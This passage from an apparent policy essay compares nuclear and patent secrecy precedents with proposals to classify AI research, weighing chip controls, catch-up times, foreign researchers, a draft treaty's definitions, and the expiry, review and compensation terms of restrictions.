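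### Nuclear, patent and AI research compared

| | Nuclear research, 1946 | Inventions in patent applications, 1951 | AI research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The government and its contractors | Companies, contractors, government staff and lone inventors | Mostly private companies, with some universities |
| Scarce material that governments can control | Plutonium and enriched uranium | None for most inventions | Advanced chips, but many experiments need only a few |
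| How fast others catch up | Four years for the Soviet Union, with the help of spies | Varies widely | Three to six months for China, by recent estimates |
| Foreigners taking part | Refugee scientists and a British team, inside a government project | Some foreign applicants | Many, in American companies and in foreign ones |
| How clearly officials can define the subject | Fairly clearly for weapons and bomb material, poorly for basic science | No fixed subject, because an agency judges the harm | Poorly, because general and specialised AI share methods |

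In 1946 the senators were mostly deciding whether to release information the government already held. A law classifying AI research would have to take control of knowledge that private companies produced and own. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a small version of this problem with centrifuges in 1960, but it could bargain because it had data the companies wanted. AI companies are ahead of the government, so officials would have to offer something else, such as contracts or help with security.

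Governments could control chips more easily than ideas. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them. Intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. Nuclear history also suggests controlling materials first, since a general description of a bomb helped countries much less than a way to enrich uranium did.

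But the comparison with plutonium is limited, because better physics can reduce the plutonium in a bomb only so far, while the computing needed for a capable model has no known minimum. This is the best reason to think that chip controls would eventually fail without some control of research.

Rivals would catch up much faster than they did with the atomic bomb. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and in December 2026 one of Reuters' sources put the figure at 90 days. The field also changes quickly. According to a tracker cited in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in 2026. At that pace, a one-year secrecy order, the shortest term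 in the patent system, would cover about seven releases.

If other laboratories are working on the same question, most of the benefit of keeping a finding secret would come in the first few months. A government that hid a whole programme might gain more time, because rivals also learn from published work and theft.

Because many AI researchers are foreign, an American law would be even less effective. Scher and colleagues estimated how many people work at the frontier by counting the names on papers and announcements about six leading models. They found 2,708, of which 544, about a fifth, were on papers about three Chinese models. The law could not bind those researchers. It could bind the foreign staff of American companies, but requiring security clearances might drive some of them abroad. The Manhattan Project avoided this problem by including refugees and British scientists in its secret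 work.

Defining what to restrict may be the hardest part. Officials can recognise a bomb component or a method of making plutonium, even though the senators of 1946 failed to separate basic science from technique. The draft treaty would restrict a training method if it "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", so officials would have to forecast what the method will lead to. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar rule for new ways of separating isotopes, but officials could at least measure whether a process produced useful quantities.

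The precedents best support secrecy for a few specific, dangerous findings. The physicists who held back the graphite measurement were protecting one result, known to a few people, from an enemy working on the same problem. A company that finds a way to break a widely used cipher is in a similar position. Secrecy might also do less harm at the frontier of AI than it did in patents, because the leading companies already keep many of their best methods to themselves. A few hundred people probably do the most important work, so a secret project could include most of them, as the Manhattan Project did. A delay of months was small in the nuclear race, but it could matter a great deal in AI if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months might decide a war.

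The precedents weigh against classifying the whole field. Four other countries had developed the hydrogen bomb by 1968 despite American secrecy, and companies and universities know far more about AI than they knew about bombs in 1946. Scher himself notes that the secrets of AI training are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Gross found that patent secrecy drove small firms out of a field for as long as fifteen years. AI secrecy could do the same while the largest companies kept working under government contract. It would also leave fewer people able to check whether the secret systems were safe.

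The evidence supports protecting model weights and particular discoveries more than it supports making AI research secret from the moment it is created. Arms-control treaties are better precedents for people who want to stop the research altogether, and the draft treaty takes most of its inspection rules from them.

### Terms that affect how long a restriction lasts

The patent secrecy laws of 1917 and 1940 were temporary, but Congress made the secrecy power permanent in 1952. The mass release of 1945 shows how much the default matters. Secrecy orders ended unless an agency asked to keep them, and about nine in ten ended.

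The Atomic Energy Act has never set an expiry date for Restricted Data, so information from the 1940s is still secret unless officials have released it. The draft AI treaty would also last indefinitely. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but any amendment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, such as years of success in making AI systems safe. Such conditions are sensible, but the restrictions would continue until both governments agreed that they had been met.

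A requirement to renew each secrecy order does little to limit secrecy if the reviews are weak. When yearly renewal first took effect, in 1979, the agencies' reviews ended about one order in five. Renewal has since become routine. The agency that requested an order also decides whether to renew it, and agencies now lift well under 1 percent of orders a year.

Nuclear secrecy puts the burden on whoever wants information released. Mark and Scher recommend expiry dates for AI licences, so that a company would lose its permission if it failed to renew in time. Congress could also put expiry dates on the restrictions, so that an agency would lose a restriction if it missed the deadline or could not show a different official that the danger remained.

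Outside review worked best when the government had to go to court. To stop *The Progressive* from publishing, it had to persuade a judge, and the ban lasted about six months. Inventors have to bring their own challenges to secrecy orders, and by 1980 no appeal had produced a ruling. The National Security Agency's board of senior staff is a milder check, and the agency has asked for very few orders in recent years. The four safeguards that Mark and Scher list for AI licensing would also be a good minimum for limits on AI research. The patent system does not meet at least three of them, since its list of sensitive technologies is classified, no court has reviewed whether an order was justified, and the inventor has to make the case for release.

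Under the draft treaty, a researcher could ask the technical body to clarify or change a definition, but only governments could use the formal dispute procedure.

Compensation gives the government a reason to lift restrictions. Inventors can claim it under the Invention Secrecy Act, but by 1980 few had done so, and most orders cost the agencies nothing. For example, the Air Force declassified the Conductron tiles when it faced a large disposal cost, but left the secrecy order, which cost it nothing, in force for years. The Atomic Energy Act provides payment for some patents that it cancels or restricts, but has no general payment for scientists who cannot publish.

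Mark and Scher say the government might owe compensation for restricting a model's release, but they don't analyse that question. The sums could be very large, which would discourage long restrictions and could also discourage justified ones. Scher and colleagues mention a way to pay individuals, modelled on the centre that governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

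Publishing counts of secrecy orders has been useful but has not by itself shortened the secrecy. The Patent Office's figures show that the number of orders has risen every year since 2007, but agencies have kept renewing them. Nuclear secrecy has no comparable count, because information can be secret without anyone having decided to classify it. The Energy Department's list of declassification decisions covers only what officials have released, and the 2002 edition did not become public until 2009.

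The government publishes no count of the AI models it has delayed, the customers it has refused or the research it has asked companies to pause. Such a count would reveal little to a foreign government if it gave only the number, type and age of the restrictions. The ages matter most, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether the government keeps renewing old restrictions or keeps responding to new dangers.
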